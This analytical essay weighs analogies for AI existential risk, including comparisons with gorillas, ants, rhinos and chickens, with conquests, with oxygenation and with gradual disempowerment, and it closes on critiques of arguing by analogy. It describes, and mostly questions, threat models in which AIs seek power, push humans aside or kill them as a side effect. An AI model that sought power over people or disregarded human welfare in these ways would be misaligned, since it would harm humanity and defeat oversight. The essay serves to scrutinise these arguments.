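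Carlsmith notes that AIs could also form groups and invent technology, so the worry remains. AIs would be much easier to copy than people, so they might also have an advantage in numbers. But if groups and accumulated technology explain human power, a single AI slightly smarter than a person would not automatically have the power over humans that humans have over gorillas. The danger would come from a large number of AIs that had factories, money and some way of working together.

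Carlsmith gives more weight to another difference, that humans will control many aspects of how AIs develop, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. He leaves open whether that control will be good enough.

Carlsmith's own case for concern relies much more on instrumental convergence. He writes that contamination from a nuclear accident is hard to clean up but isn't trying to avoid the cleanup, whereas a power-seeking AI would be. The species comparison fits this case better than comparisons with pollution do, because it involves an opponent that can plan. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 percent, and in May 2022 he raised this to more than 10 percent. He uses "existential catastrophe" to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which covers more than extinction.

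In the first essay of a later series, *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Carlsmith calls the second species argument the most succinct argument for AI risk, despite his reservations about the comparison. His version has one premise, that advanced AIs would be like a second and more powerful advanced species on Earth, and its conclusion is "That's scary." He says that this is "very far from airtight logic" but likes it as an intuition pump, a simple case that makes an idea easier to grasp. He often says something like it when he has only two sentences to explain AI risk.

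### Conquests as a closer comparison

Some people who warn about AI also cite cases in which humans lost control to other humans, such as Cortés in Mexico, Pizarro in Peru, or the British East India Company, which began as a trading firm and ended up ruling much of India. These cases avoid the threshold problem because both sides had language, governments and armies. Pizarro had only a few hundred Spaniards when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa. A small group can therefore take over a society of millions that is able to fight back.

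Conquests such as Pizarro's of the Inca Empire are poor evidence that greater intelligence decides who wins. Pizarro's men were no cleverer than the Incas, but they had horses, steel and local allies, and civil war and disease had already weakened the empire. Such conquests make it easier to believe that a takeover could succeed against people, but harder to believe that a gap in intelligence usually decides the outcome. A defender might answer that if such modest advantages were enough for Pizarro, the much larger advantages of a superintelligence should be more than enough. That is plausible, but it needs to be supported by an account of what the AI could do, which Pizarro's example doesn't provide.

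The conquests also differ from the gorilla comparison in their aftermath. The Spanish had a reason to keep many of the people they conquered alive, because they wanted labor and tribute, but an AI might have no such reason.

### What each animal shows

People who use the comparison usually pick an animal without explaining why. The choice matters because gorillas, ants, rhinos and chickens have suffered from humans in different ways, and each supports a different claim about AI.

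The gorilla comparison illustrates dependence. Whether gorillas survive is up to people, some of whom work hard to protect them and some of whom want their forest for other uses. The comparison is equally useful to people who expect a superintelligence to protect humans and people who don't, because both can agree that humans would not be the ones deciding.

The physicist Stephen Hawking used ants to illustrate incidental harm. In October 2015 he answered questions on Reddit, and *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprinted some of his answers. A teacher of AI, tired of having the same "Terminator Conversation" with every class, had asked whether Hawking really believed in evil machines. Hawking replied that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". He wrote that you are probably not an ant-hater who steps on ants out of malice, but if you are in charge of a hydroelectric project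 and there is an anthill in the area to be flooded, "too bad for the ants".

In Hawking's example, a green energy project floods the anthill, so the harm comes from something that many people would approve of. The example appears again in his last writings, which the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018) quotes. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, tells almost the same story in Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*. In his version, you discover the anthill just before you turn on the water, and you flood it anyway because the ants matter too little to stop you.

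In the anthill analogy, a dam floods one colony, but the same kind of ant survives elsewhere. The analogy extends to human extinction only if an AI's project would ruin every place where people live. Some suggested projects, such as enclosing the sun to collect its light, are that large, but the analogy gives no reason to expect an AI to undertake them.

Another question came from a biologist, who suspected that Hawking was treating AI as a new species competing for the same resources. The biologist wrote that species compete because billions of years of selection have optimized them for reproduction, and that an AI might have no interest in reproducing. Hawking agreed that people should not assume AIs will have the goals of evolved creatures. He then defended his concern by appealing to instrumental convergence, citing the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, and did not use the comparison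 with animals.

Tegmark's best-known example is the West African black rhino. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023), an essay for *Time*, he says that humans drove it extinct because we were smarter than the rhinos and had different goals for "their habitats and horns", "not because we were rhino-haters". He predicts that a superintelligence would most likely kill us as a "banal side effect" that we could no more foresee than the rhinos could.

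Tegmark is right that hatred did not drive the rhinos to extinction, but their deaths were hardly a side effect, since poachers killed them deliberately to sell their horns. Because the rhino's body contained something valuable, the case fits Yudkowsky's remark about atoms better than it fits the analogy of a flooded anthill. Tegmark's essay has a much better example of a side effect, in which an AI removes the oxygen from the atmosphere to reduce metal corrosion.

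The extinction of the West African black rhino also shows that a gap in intelligence only partly explains why animals die out. This rhino was a subspecies, and other black rhinos still live in eastern and southern Africa. They are no cleverer, so humans had the same advantage over both. That advantage explains why no rhinos could save themselves. Whether they survived depended on human motives and institutions, such as the demand for horns and how well guards protected the animals, and on how many rhinos there were to begin with.

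Many people wanted the western rhinos to live, but their concern was not enough to stop a much smaller number of poachers. Likewise, if there were many powerful AIs, the goodwill of most of them might not help humans much.

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, uses chickens as his example. In June 2025, on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, he advised anyone who wondered how it felt not to be "the apex intelligence" to "ask a chicken", according to the transcript in The Singju Post's *Godfather of AI* (2025). He had just said that there was no way to prevent a superintelligence from getting rid of us if it wanted to, and that research should therefore aim to make sure it never wants to. He used the chicken to show how helpless we would be, not how we might be exploited, although most listeners probably thought of farms.

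Chickens are an odd example of extinction, since people breed billions of them a year because they are useful. The same is true of the factory-farmed cows that Tegmark mentions in his essay as animals that have lost control over their destiny. Farm animals show that a species can suffer greatly without being in danger of extinction.

| Animal | What people do to it | What became of it | What the comparison needs to be true of an AI |
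|---|---|---|---|
| Gorilla | Control the land it lives on | Survives, but endangered | It has power over humans, and its motives can be anything |
| Ants at a dam | Flood the colony while building something else | The colony dies and the species survives | Its projects ruin every place people live, and it cares too little to change them |
| West African black rhino | Kill it for its horns | Extinct, though other black rhinos survive | It has a use for human bodies or for what they contain |
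| Chicken | Breed it, confine it and eat it | Extremely numerous | It has a lasting need for something that humans provide |

Of the four animals, only the rhino went extinct, and people killed it on purpose. None of them died out as a side effect, which is what Hawking and Tegmark were warning about. Many species probably have died out that way, but those cases are less familiar.

Tegmark uses an orangutan to rebut one claim, that more intelligent beings are automatically kinder. He asks whether this claim would reassure an orangutan whose forest was being cut down. His argument doesn't require the orangutan to resemble humanity, because one case of a more intelligent species harming a less intelligent one is enough to show that greater kindness isn't automatic.

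### The comparison in campaigns and interviews

In October 2025, several Nobel laureates and celebrities signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligent AI until experts agree that it can be developed safely. The signatories included the businessman Richard Branson and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. Tegmark defended the call in a radio interview, The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), relying heavily on comparisons with animals. When the host, Marco Werman, asked what made superintelligence threatening, Tegmark told listeners to go to a zoo and ask whether the humans or the tigers were in the cages. He said that humans dominate tigers because we are smarter, and that things went badly for the Neanderthals for the same reason. Archaeologists have not settled why the Neanderthals disappeared, so that example is weaker than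 the one about tigers.

Werman then asked Tegmark how a superintelligence could become uncontrollable. Tegmark gave the example of lions, which cannot predict how people will trick them and do not understand how a rifle works. He also cited a "North American black rhino" that humans had driven to extinction in the last few decades. Black rhinos are African, so he presumably meant the West African black rhino.

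The lion analogy explains why Tegmark could not describe the AI's plan in detail, since a less intelligent party should not expect to foresee what a more intelligent one will do. But it does not show that such a plan exists. Werman had asked for a mechanism, so this answer will satisfy only people who already believe that a superintelligence would find a way.

Tegmark also cited Turing, who he said had predicted in 1951 that if we built "a new species of superintelligent robots", they would be in charge by default. Tegmark was probably referring to a lecture in which, as Russell quotes it, Turing said that we should expect "the machines to take control" at some stage. The two statements are close in meaning, but the word "species" is Tegmark's.

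Calling AI a species matters for policy. Tegmark distinguishes between AI tools, which people can control and mostly want, and a "new, smarter species", which he says a few companies are trying to bring to Earth without asking anyone. Governments can regulate tools as they regulate cars or medicines, but building a new species looks more like inviting an alien invasion, a comparison Tegmark makes himself, and it seems obvious that everyone should have a say in that. People can agree that the public should decide about superintelligence without accepting that it would be a species, but calling it one makes his conclusion feel much more natural.

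Hinton argues similarly but pays more attention to exceptions. *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* reports that he told listeners of the *Big Technology* podcast to ask themselves how many examples they knew of a much smarter thing being controlled by a less smart one. This argument is more ambitious than the chicken comparison because he appeals to all cases where one thing is much smarter than another, and suggests that the less intelligent side is very rarely in control.

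In the *Diary of a CEO* interview, Hinton gave his own example of babies controlling their mothers, which they can do because evolution has made it hard for a mother to bear the sound of her baby crying. He also described a good outcome in which a company's dim chief executive makes suggestions and a brilliant assistant carries them out. In the bad outcome, the assistant starts to wonder why she needs him. In both examples, the less intelligent side stays in control because of what the other side wants, and the size of the intelligence gap matters much less. The examples support Hinton's view that research should focus on what AIs want. He guesses that there is a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI wiping us out, an estimate he calls "just gut".

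By October 2026, Hinton was comparing AIs to aliens. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had attacked his predictions, and Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that Hinton answered him in *The Guardian* and joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. Comparing AIs to aliens avoids arguments about whether humans are more like gorillas or chickens. But people have thousands of years of experience with animals and none with aliens, so the comparison lacks the historical evidence that made the argument from other species worth considering.

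## The argument from oxygenation and other unintended mass extinctions

People who compare AI with the Great Oxidation Event argue that a large enough machine economy could make Earth unfit for humans through its ordinary activity, without any AI having to outwit us. This is a different point from Russell's or Hinton's. The oxygen that poisoned microbes about 2.4 billion years ago came from other microbes that were no more intelligent, whereas gorillas, rhinos and chickens were all harmed by a more intelligent species.

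### How oxygen built up

The oxygen came from cyanobacteria, microbes that still live in almost every sunlit body of water. Like plants, they use sunlight to make sugars from carbon dioxide and water. Splitting the water produces oxygen, which the cells release as waste. Other photosynthetic microbes relied on scarcer ingredients, such as hydrogen sulfide, and produced no oxygen.

For a long time hardly any of this oxygen stayed in the air. It reacted with iron dissolved in the sea, forming rusty minerals that sank to the seabed, and with volcanic gases such as hydrogen. Geologists call these sinks. Grist's *When a species poisons an entire planet*, a popular account, describes the next stage as saturation, when the sinks could absorb no more and oxygen built up in the water and the air.

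Saturation is a slight simplification, because volcanoes never stopped supplying fresh gases. What mattered was the balance between two rates:

yearly change in oxygen = oxygen left over after decay − oxygen taken up by sinks

A dead microbe uses up about as much oxygen in rotting as it produced in growing, so oxygen is left over only if mud buries some of the remains first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this surplus is 100 units a year. If rocks and volcanic gases can absorb 110, the air stays almost free of oxygen. If they can absorb only 95, then 5 units a year accumulate, even though the microbes haven't changed. Geologists still disagree about how much of the actual rise in oxygen came from the microbes and how much from a decline in absorption.

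Oxygen was dangerous to anaerobes, organisms that live without it. Inside a cell, it forms reactive molecules that damage DNA and disable enzymes, and many anaerobes had little defense against them. Oxygen probably also destroyed much of the methane that had kept the planet warm, which may have helped cause severe ice ages that would have harmed cyanobacteria as well.

A comparison with an AI economy matches these steps roughly as follows:

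| Oxygenation | A machine economy | What has to be true for the match to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Cyanobacteria live on light, water and a few nutrients | Automated companies mine, build and generate power | The companies can keep going without human workers or customers |
| Each cell releases oxygen | Factories pollute, and solar farms and data centers take up land | The damage hurts people much more than machines |
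| Iron and volcanic gases take up the oxygen | Spare land, clean water, regulation and welfare payments soften the damage | These buffers last long enough for the economy to grow very large |
| Oxygen outpaces the sinks | Growth outpaces the buffers | Nobody slows the growth in time |
| Anaerobes die or survive where oxygen does not reach | People run short of food, water or breathable air | No refuge can support people for long |

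The buffers are the most useful part of the comparison for people worried about AI, because similar buffers could make a dangerous trend look harmless for years. The comparison fits land use less well. Oxygen was a waste product, whereas a solar farm on a wheat field takes something people were using, which is closer to species displacement than to poisoning. An AI economy would also have to control some kinds of pollution, because chip factories require extremely clean air and water.

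### Who has compared AI with oxygen

Few published works use this comparison. Kristian Rönn, an entrepreneur who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and now runs a company that develops ways to track AI chips, has done the most to connect the two subjects. In *Darwinian Traps and Existential Risks* (2024), the first of three posts summarizing his book *The Darwinian Trap*, he introduces "Darwinian demons", his name for selection pressures that reward harmful behavior. For example, a cancer cell that divides quickly outcompetes its neighbors until it kills the body they all depend on. Similarly, a fishing company that ignores its quota earns more than one that respects it, until the fish run out.

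Rönn also argues for a strong form of the indifference claim, that when resources are limited, anyone who optimizes for one thing while being indifferent to another is by default working against the other. Oxygenation fits this rule poorly, since cyanobacteria were indifferent to animals yet made them possible. A weaker rule, that large changes tend to hurt creatures adapted to the old conditions, is easier to defend. It is enough for his purposes because humans are adapted to today's air and climate.

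Rönn brings up oxygen in the second post, *The Fragility of Life Hypothesis and the Evolution of Cooperation* (2024). He suggests that life may tend to destroy itself, and that we could easily fail to notice because only survivors can look back. He imagines 10 billion sealed rooms, each with its own ecosystem, in which a gene for reckless consumption keeps appearing. After 126 generations, only one room still contains life. This result follows if a sixth of the remaining rooms die in each generation, since 10 billion × (5/6)¹²⁶ is about 1. The people in the last room would wrongly conclude from their long, unbroken history that life is safe.

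As evidence that life is fragile, Rönn lists six catastrophes that living things may have caused, beginning with the Great Oxidation Event. He attributes four to bacteria or algae and two to land plants. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *Darwinian Demons* (2025), he says that algae or bacteria arguably caused four of six mass extinctions. That matches his list, but the list omits the extinction that killed the dinosaurs, which most scientists attribute to an asteroid. He chose the six events because life may have caused them, so we can't use them to estimate what share of all mass extinctions life caused. He also says that volcanic eruptions preceded two of the six.

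Elsewhere, the second post lists AI as a present danger alongside nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, but Rönn never says there that AI would do to humans what cyanobacteria did to anaerobes. In the interview, he compares people in an AI-run society to rats in a big city, who might get some of the wealth but would have no control over their surroundings.

The indi.ca blog essay *Climate Change Is The Birth Of AI* makes the oxygenation argument directly, with carbon dioxide in place of oxygen. It describes our time, as if in retrospect, as the period when machines began changing the atmosphere. It argues that we attribute the oxygen to cyanobacteria and not to the microbes they evolved from, so we might attribute carbon emissions to machines and not to the humans who built them. The essay adds that training a common AI model around 2020 emitted nearly 60 times as much carbon as an average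 person does in a year. But that is only the yearly emissions of about 60 people, and people still burn most fossil fuel for their own purposes, such as heating and transport. *The Great Oxygenation Event*, an online reference page from You On AI Field Guide, also applies the pattern to AI but acknowledges that doing so is controversial.

Writers looking for precedents often choose other cases. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a long catalogue of historical analogies for AI risks, opens with conquests, invasive species on islands, and cancer.

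The posts collected as *Substrate Needs Convergence* make a similar argument directly about machines. They claim that self-sufficient machine ecosystems would gradually change under evolutionary pressure to expand, until Earth became uninhabitable for biological life. *The convergent dynamic we missed* argues that no method of control can catch most of the effects that interacting AI components have on their surroundings. It adds that some of those effects help the hardware persist or multiply, and that the conditions the hardware needs are toxic to us. The theory's supporters conclude that coexistence is impossible in principle and that nobody should build such systems. This conclusion is too strong, because some effects could escape control without reaching lethal levels, and cyanobacteria have shared the planet with anaerobes for more than two billion years.

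### Many AIs and no takeover

The oxygen comparison suits people who expect many competing AIs. Cyanobacteria changed the atmosphere together, though no single one could have, and there was never a moment when they took over. The comparison can therefore be used to answer a common objection to stories of AI takeover, that no single system could defeat all of humanity. If the danger comes from the combined effect of many systems, making each one obedient to its owner might not remove it.

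Rönn told Clearer Thinking that he worries more about such gradual scenarios than about a sudden loss of control, partly because making AI models smarter seems to take exponentially more computing power, which suggests slower progress. He allows that a breakthrough in self-improving AI could change that. As an example of competitive pressure, he cites the heads of the leading AI companies, who signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but did not sign the open letter calling for a pause. A company that paused alone would lose investors and staff to its rivals.

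*Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a 2023 opinion piece in Scientific American, extends the argument from companies to countries. It describes two hypothetical AI-run states in which humans no longer contribute much to the economy. One devotes itself to its people's every need, while the other spends less on people and more on resources and technology. The second becomes more powerful, might conquer the first, and might eventually get rid of its own humans.

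How much competition would penalize a state for supporting humans depends on how much that support costs. Suppose a state that reinvests all its output grows by 30 percent a year, and spending on humans reduces growth in proportion. A state that spends half its output on humans grows by 15 percent a year, and after 20 years a rival that started at the same size and spent nothing on them is nearly 12 times larger. If the state spends only 1 percent, it grows by 29.7 percent a year, and the rival ends up about 5 percent larger. Competition could therefore ruin a state that kept humans in great luxury, but a rich machine economy might be able to support them modestly for a very long time without falling far behind.

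The same article also draws a hopeful lesson from biology. Bacteria survived the evolution of animals and plants, and some found new homes in animals' guts. The article suggests that since machines do not need oxygen or food, we might persuade them to mine the outer planets and leave the Earth to us.

### A world that stops growing food

The fullest story of an unplanned extinction is in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. They wrote it to answer people who hear that AI could kill everyone and ask "But how?" They describe five scenarios, one in which nobody intends to kill and four in which the intent belongs to states, institutions, individuals or AIs. They consider all five preventable.

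The unintentional scenario begins with AI models handling business correspondence and humanoid robots doing the laundry and the accounts. Many people come to see their robots as friends, and some countries grant robots legal rights. From 2030, robots join the workforce as legal persons, promising to give their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators. They soon do almost all valuable work and become the main buyers of goods and services, so stock markets can rise while people get poorer. AI politicians, who began as advisers, win office in some countries.

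Farming then becomes less profitable than covering the land with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines. Food runs short, and pollution that is toxic to humans but harmless to machines increases in some regions. People protest, but they have little money and few votes, and robots outnumber them. Within a few years of the world giving up agriculture, most of the remaining humans die of starvation or other side effects.

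By a rough estimate, this economy would have to generate about 40 times as much electricity as the world now uses before its solar panels covered as much land as crops do. A square kilometer of solar farm can produce around 80 gigawatt-hours a year, so meeting the world's present demand for electricity would take about 400,000 square kilometers, while crops cover roughly 15 million. Deserts are also often sunnier and cheaper sites for panels than cropland. If electricity use doubled every two years, it would reach 40 times today's level in about eleven years. Even with such extraordinarily fast growth, people would have years of rising food prices in which to see what was happening.

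The scenario also involves more deliberate killing than its label suggests. Critch and Tsimerman say that nobody in it has the goal of killing humans, but some of the protesters turn violent and machines kill them "as pests". Most people die of hunger, so the deaths are still mainly side effects. By contrast, their scenario of intentional killing by AI ends with machines harvesting humans and other living things for building materials and fuel. This is essentially Yudkowsky's remark about atoms, so they classify as intentional what he offered as an example of killing without hatred.

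### Institutions that no longer need people

Unlike cyanobacteria, human institutions have a reason not to poison the people around them, since companies need customers and workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could remove this reason without any AI seizing power. Its argument begins where the story of automated companies in *TASRA* ends, with an economy that can run without people.

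Kulveit and colleagues say that people keep institutions working in their favor deliberately, through voting, boycotts, strikes and what they choose to buy, but also because institutions need human labor and thought to function. This second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen the world without it. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and labor's share of national income has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. If AIs did most of the work, most of that money would stop going to workers, and businesses would have less reason to produce what people want.

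Kulveit and colleagues' best historical evidence comes from rentier states, which live off oil or similar income and depend less on taxing their citizens. Such governments tend to be less responsive to the public, which supports the claim that people lose political influence when a government doesn't need their taxes. But several of these states, including Kuwait and Qatar, give their citizens generous benefits, although migrant workers fare much worse. Rentier states are therefore much weaker evidence that such a government would let its people starve. Kulveit and colleagues might reply that even these governments need human police, soldiers and officials, whom AI could replace.

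Kulveit and colleagues also explain why noticing the problem may not be enough to stop it. If a government taxes AI companies and shares out the money, for example, people can eat, but they rely on a state that no longer needs them. Companies that profit from automation can use the profits to lobby against limits on it. A country that limits AI anyway may fall behind countries that do not. They list possible remedies, such as mandatory human oversight and progressive taxes on AI revenue, but they think nobody has a concrete and plausible plan.

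The paper's main concern is permanent loss of human influence, which could end in extinction. In milder versions, people stay rich but play no part in most economic activity. In more extreme ones, AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues also quote a much bleaker forecast that Critch made in 2024. He gave a 50 percent chance, on top of other risks, that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction, with the last survivors most likely dying in the 2040s. The quoted passage includes no calculation for the 50 percent figure.

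The main arguments of both texts rest on claims about wages, land prices and political power, and oxygenation plays no part in them. In their unintentional scenario, Critch and Tsimerman come closest to comparing species when they use the word "pests". Kulveit and colleagues compare powerless humans to cattle on an industrial farm, and harmful ideas that spread among people to parasites.

### Did oxygen cause a mass extinction?

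Popular accounts confidently describe a large loss of life. Grist refers to a mass extinction of countless species of bacteria. The novelist Hugh Howey says in *The Virus* that anaerobic life was "utterly destroyed", but this cannot be right, because most of the bacteria in the human gut are anaerobes. Centauri Dreams' *A New Context for Complex Life* (2017) gives the standard account, including "an early and huge extinction event", then discusses newer research that complicates it.

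There is very good evidence that oxygen rose. Sulfur in rocks older than about 2.4 billion years shows an unusual pattern of isotopes (heavier and lighter forms of the same element). That pattern forms and survives only when the air contains almost no oxygen, and it disappears from later rocks. Some evidence suggests that oxygen came and went for around 200 million years before it stayed for good. The research that Centauri Dreams reports, by the geochemist Michael Kipp and his team, used selenium in ancient rocks to infer that oxygen in parts of the ocean rose for roughly a quarter of a billion years and then fell again.

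None of this evidence measures how many organisms died. Paleontologists measure later mass extinctions by tracking which shells and skeletons disappear from one rock layer to the next. Microbes have neither, and their rare fossils look much alike. A rock's chemistry can show which kinds of metabolism were common, but not how many species there were.

Biologists also use genes as evidence, comparing those of living microbes to work out how the microbes are related and estimate when particular abilities evolved. Lifeboat Foundation's *Aerobic respiration began hundreds of millions of years earlier than previously thought* describes an MIT study of this general kind, which suggests that some microbes could use oxygen long before it became a permanent part of the atmosphere. If so, some microbes had already adapted by then, perhaps where cyanobacteria produced small local supplies. But groups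 that died out completely left no genes to compare. The shape of the family tree might in principle show a burst of extinctions, although mathematical biologists have found that very different histories of extinction can produce the same tree of surviving species.

Anaerobes also had many places to escape the oxygen. Much of the deep ocean remained without it for more than a billion years afterward, and anaerobes still live in mud, waterlogged soil and hot springs. They had a long time to evolve defenses or move. Even a microbe that reproduced only once a year would have gone through 100 million generations in 100 million years.

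Oxygen very likely killed many microbes and drove others out of their habitats. Its toxicity makes a mass extinction a reasonable guess, but nobody has shown that one occurred, so the event is a weaker existence proof than popular accounts suggest. The slowness of oxygenation is still no reassurance about AI, because a machine economy that changed the air or water within decades would give humans no time to evolve, and they could not survive by moving into mud as some microbes did.

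### The plants that may have suffocated the sea

The deaths in the Late Devonian extinction, about 375 to 360 million years ago, are much better documented. The extinction came in several pulses and eliminated a large share of marine species, including many reef-building animals and most of the armored fish that had been among the sea's top predators. One suspected cause is the spread of land plants, which is why the extinction is on Rönn's list. An essay in the magazine *Noema* also uses this case.

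In the proposed mechanism, plants broke up rock and created soil as they grew larger and developed deeper roots, and rain washed nutrients such as phosphorus into rivers and then the sea. Algae fed on the nutrients and multiplied. When the algae died, their decay used up oxygen in the water, and animals suffocated. Fertilizer runoff from farms has the same effect today in the Gulf of Mexico, where part of the seabed becomes a "dead zone" every summer. The plants may also have removed enough carbon dioxide from the air to cool the climate.

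If trees caused the Devonian extinctions, they killed corals and fish that they never met or competed with, which would be an excellent example of extinction as a side effect. But scientists have proposed other causes, including volcanic eruptions, and several may have combined. The Devonian deaths are well documented but their cause is uncertain, while oxygenation has a known cause but poorly documented deaths. Neither is therefore the single well-documented case that an existence proof requires, although together they make it hard to believe that harm on this scale needs an enemy.

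### What changes when someone can see it coming

Cyanobacteria and trees had no intelligence, so what they did cannot show that the more intelligent side wins. The oxygen case does not strengthen a worry about superintelligence based on the gorilla analogy. If anything, it is a reason to focus less on superintelligence, because it suggests that many quite ordinary AIs might be enough to do the damage.

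Cyanobacteria also could not know what they were doing, whereas an AI able to run a mining company could predict that its waste would poison a city's water, probably before anyone else did. The poisoning might still be nobody's aim, but it would not be an accident. To explain why the AI carried on, we would need to assume either that it gave people's lives no weight, which is the first premise of the argument about resources, or that competition left it no choice, and the example of cyanobacteria is not evidence for either assumption.

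Humans, too, can foresee dangers, and have sometimes acted in time. In the 1970s, chemists warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of these gases, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. Efforts to limit climate change have gone less well. Rönn, who has been part of Sweden's delegation to the UN climate talks, told Clearer Thinking that the agreements have helped, but that countries set their own deadlines and nothing really enforces them. He is not optimistic that people will avoid major climate disasters without new technology.

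The ozone treaty was easier because only a few companies made the gases and they could develop substitutes, whereas almost everyone uses fossil fuels. AI resembles fossil fuels in how profitable it could be, but its supply chain is more like that of the ozone-destroying gases. Rönn points out that roughly two companies design the chips for advanced AI, and one Taiwanese company manufactures them with machines it depends on one Dutch company to supply. Governments could slow AI development through these companies, as long as the machine economy still had to buy its chips from them.

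## The objection that the analogies persuade without being evidence

Some critics think we can learn little about AI from analogies to oxygen or gorillas, whether or not the biology is right. Matthew Barnett made the fullest case for this view in 2024. He accepts that an analogy can explain an unfamiliar idea or convey how someone pictures the future. But he objects that audiences mistake analogies for arguments, and that speakers often want them to.

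Barnett collected ten examples. Russell said that building AI was "sort of like" inviting a superior alien species to be our slaves forever. The podcaster Rob Wiblin compared studying today's AI to studying sea snails to find out how octopuses will think, before any octopus exists. Carlsmith used the example of an engineered virus that gets harder to contain once it escapes, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener used the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice. None of the ten is about an extinct species, but Barnett's objections apply at least as well to analogies with rhinos and microbes.

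Barnett argues that the similarities in such comparisons are shallow, yet listeners come away feeling that they have a model of how AI will behave. Wiblin uses the octopus to make one modest point, that future AIs may think in ways that today's AIs do not reveal. But Barnett thinks such comparisons usually plant "a detailed-yet-false picture" in people's minds, even when the speaker never claims to be offering a model. Someone who hears about gorillas, for example, may start to imagine AIs as a wild population that breeds, spreads and wants territory. The two sides disagree partly about whether AIs will be like that.

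Barnett also thinks that people choose analogies for the feeling they produce, which is why he offered a golden retriever in place of Cotra's chimpanzee. When readers challenged him, he added that the chimpanzee may be the worse match, because developers select AIs for good behavior and nobody breeds chimpanzees for it. He complains that people who worry about AI readily explain what is wrong with comparing it to a toaster or Google Maps, but don't give the chimpanzee the same scrutiny. Cotra, for example, pointed out that programmers decided what Google Maps should do and wrote code to make it do that, and that modern AIs aren't made this way. Barnett agrees with her on this. In his experience, people on forums such as LessWrong object far more to comparing AIs to domesticated animals than to comparing them to aliens, even though no one has ever observed an alien.

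Barnett thinks an analogy can become evidence only if the writer treats it as one member of a reference class, deliberately searches for all the other members, including counterexamples, and works out the base rate. Otherwise, he thinks people should drop the comparison and argue directly about how AIs work.

### Why a hand-picked case proves so little

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that powerful newcomers usually drive the less capable species they meet to extinction. A writer then describes a species that died out in this way. How much the example should change the reader's estimate depends on how the writer found it.

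If the writer went looking for a case that fits, the search would almost certainly succeed. There have been millions of species, and some of them have died out after meeting a more capable one, whether or not that is the usual result. Say that the chance of finding a fitting case is 0.99 if the general claim is true and 0.95 if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, the reader's new probability is

(0.1 × 0.99) / (0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.099 / 0.954 ≈ 10.4%

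If the writer instead drew one case at random from a complete list, an extinction would be much more informative. Say that the chance of drawing one is 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. Then the new probability is

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.06 / 0.15 = 40%

All these numbers are invented, and the same ones can be used to work out other cases:

| What the writer presents | Reader's probability afterwards |
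|---|---|
| One extinction, picked because it fits | 10.4% |
| Ten extinctions, all picked because they fit | 14% at most |
| One extinction, drawn at random | 40% |
| Five cases drawn at random, of which one is an extinction | 2.5% |

Adding more examples helps very little. The 14 percent in the second row assumes that each search was an independent test, but a writer who can find one fitting case can probably find ten, so the real figure would be closer to 10.4 percent. In the last row, the reader ends up less convinced than before, even though the writer has presented a real extinction. An honest sample is evidence in large part because it can count against the person who collected it.

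None of this affects the use of these comparisons as existence proofs, where one case is enough however the writer found it.

Even the 40 percent figure is only about animals. Suppose a reader thinks there is a one in five chance that what holds for animals also holds for AIs, and that if it doesn't, the animal cases should not change their opinion about AI. Raising the probability of the claim about animals by 30 percentage points then raises the probability of the matching claim about AIs by only 6 points. Counting the biological cases properly would make the 40 percent figure more accurate, but it would not help the reader judge whether what holds for animals also holds for AIs.

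### What Barnett's readers replied

In one of the many replies to Barnett's essay, a reader argued that he had no real alternative to analogy. The AIs in dispute do not exist yet, so nobody can inspect them, and any forecast has to start from something that does exist. Barnett called his own view of the future a "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends. The reader answered that this also relies on a comparison, between today's AIs and later ones, and that an explicit analogy at least lets people see what the argument is.

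Barnett described AIs as being born into our society to fill "human-shaped holes". They would speak our languages and befriend hundreds of millions of people, while we inspected them and selected the ones we liked. Another reader noticed that this passage makes AIs sound like children. Having them around us all the time is a comforting thought if they are like children, but it would be alarming after a description of unreadable minds that had learned about manipulating people from the internet. The reader thought a hidden analogy was worse than an open one because people may mistake it for a technical argument. Barnett replied that he had set the passage apart as deliberately evocative, and he then made the label more explicit. The defense is fair, but the exchange shows how hard it is to describe future AIs without an analogy.

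A third reader, who does expect AIs to be like aliens, agreed with almost every sentence of Barnett's picture, except for his claim that our engineering will directly determine how AIs behave. This is probably the most useful reply, because it suggests that calling AIs aliens or newcomers to society makes little difference to what people expect in the near future. The two disagree about how much control training gives developers over an AI, and neither picture helps to settle that.

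Some readers objected to judging an analogy by the thing it mentions rather than by the point the speaker wants to make. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings, and nobody objects that fields and strings differ in other ways. By this standard, Hawking's anthill is a good answer to a student who thinks that only evil machines could kill us, but a poor one if the student asks how likely machines are to kill us.

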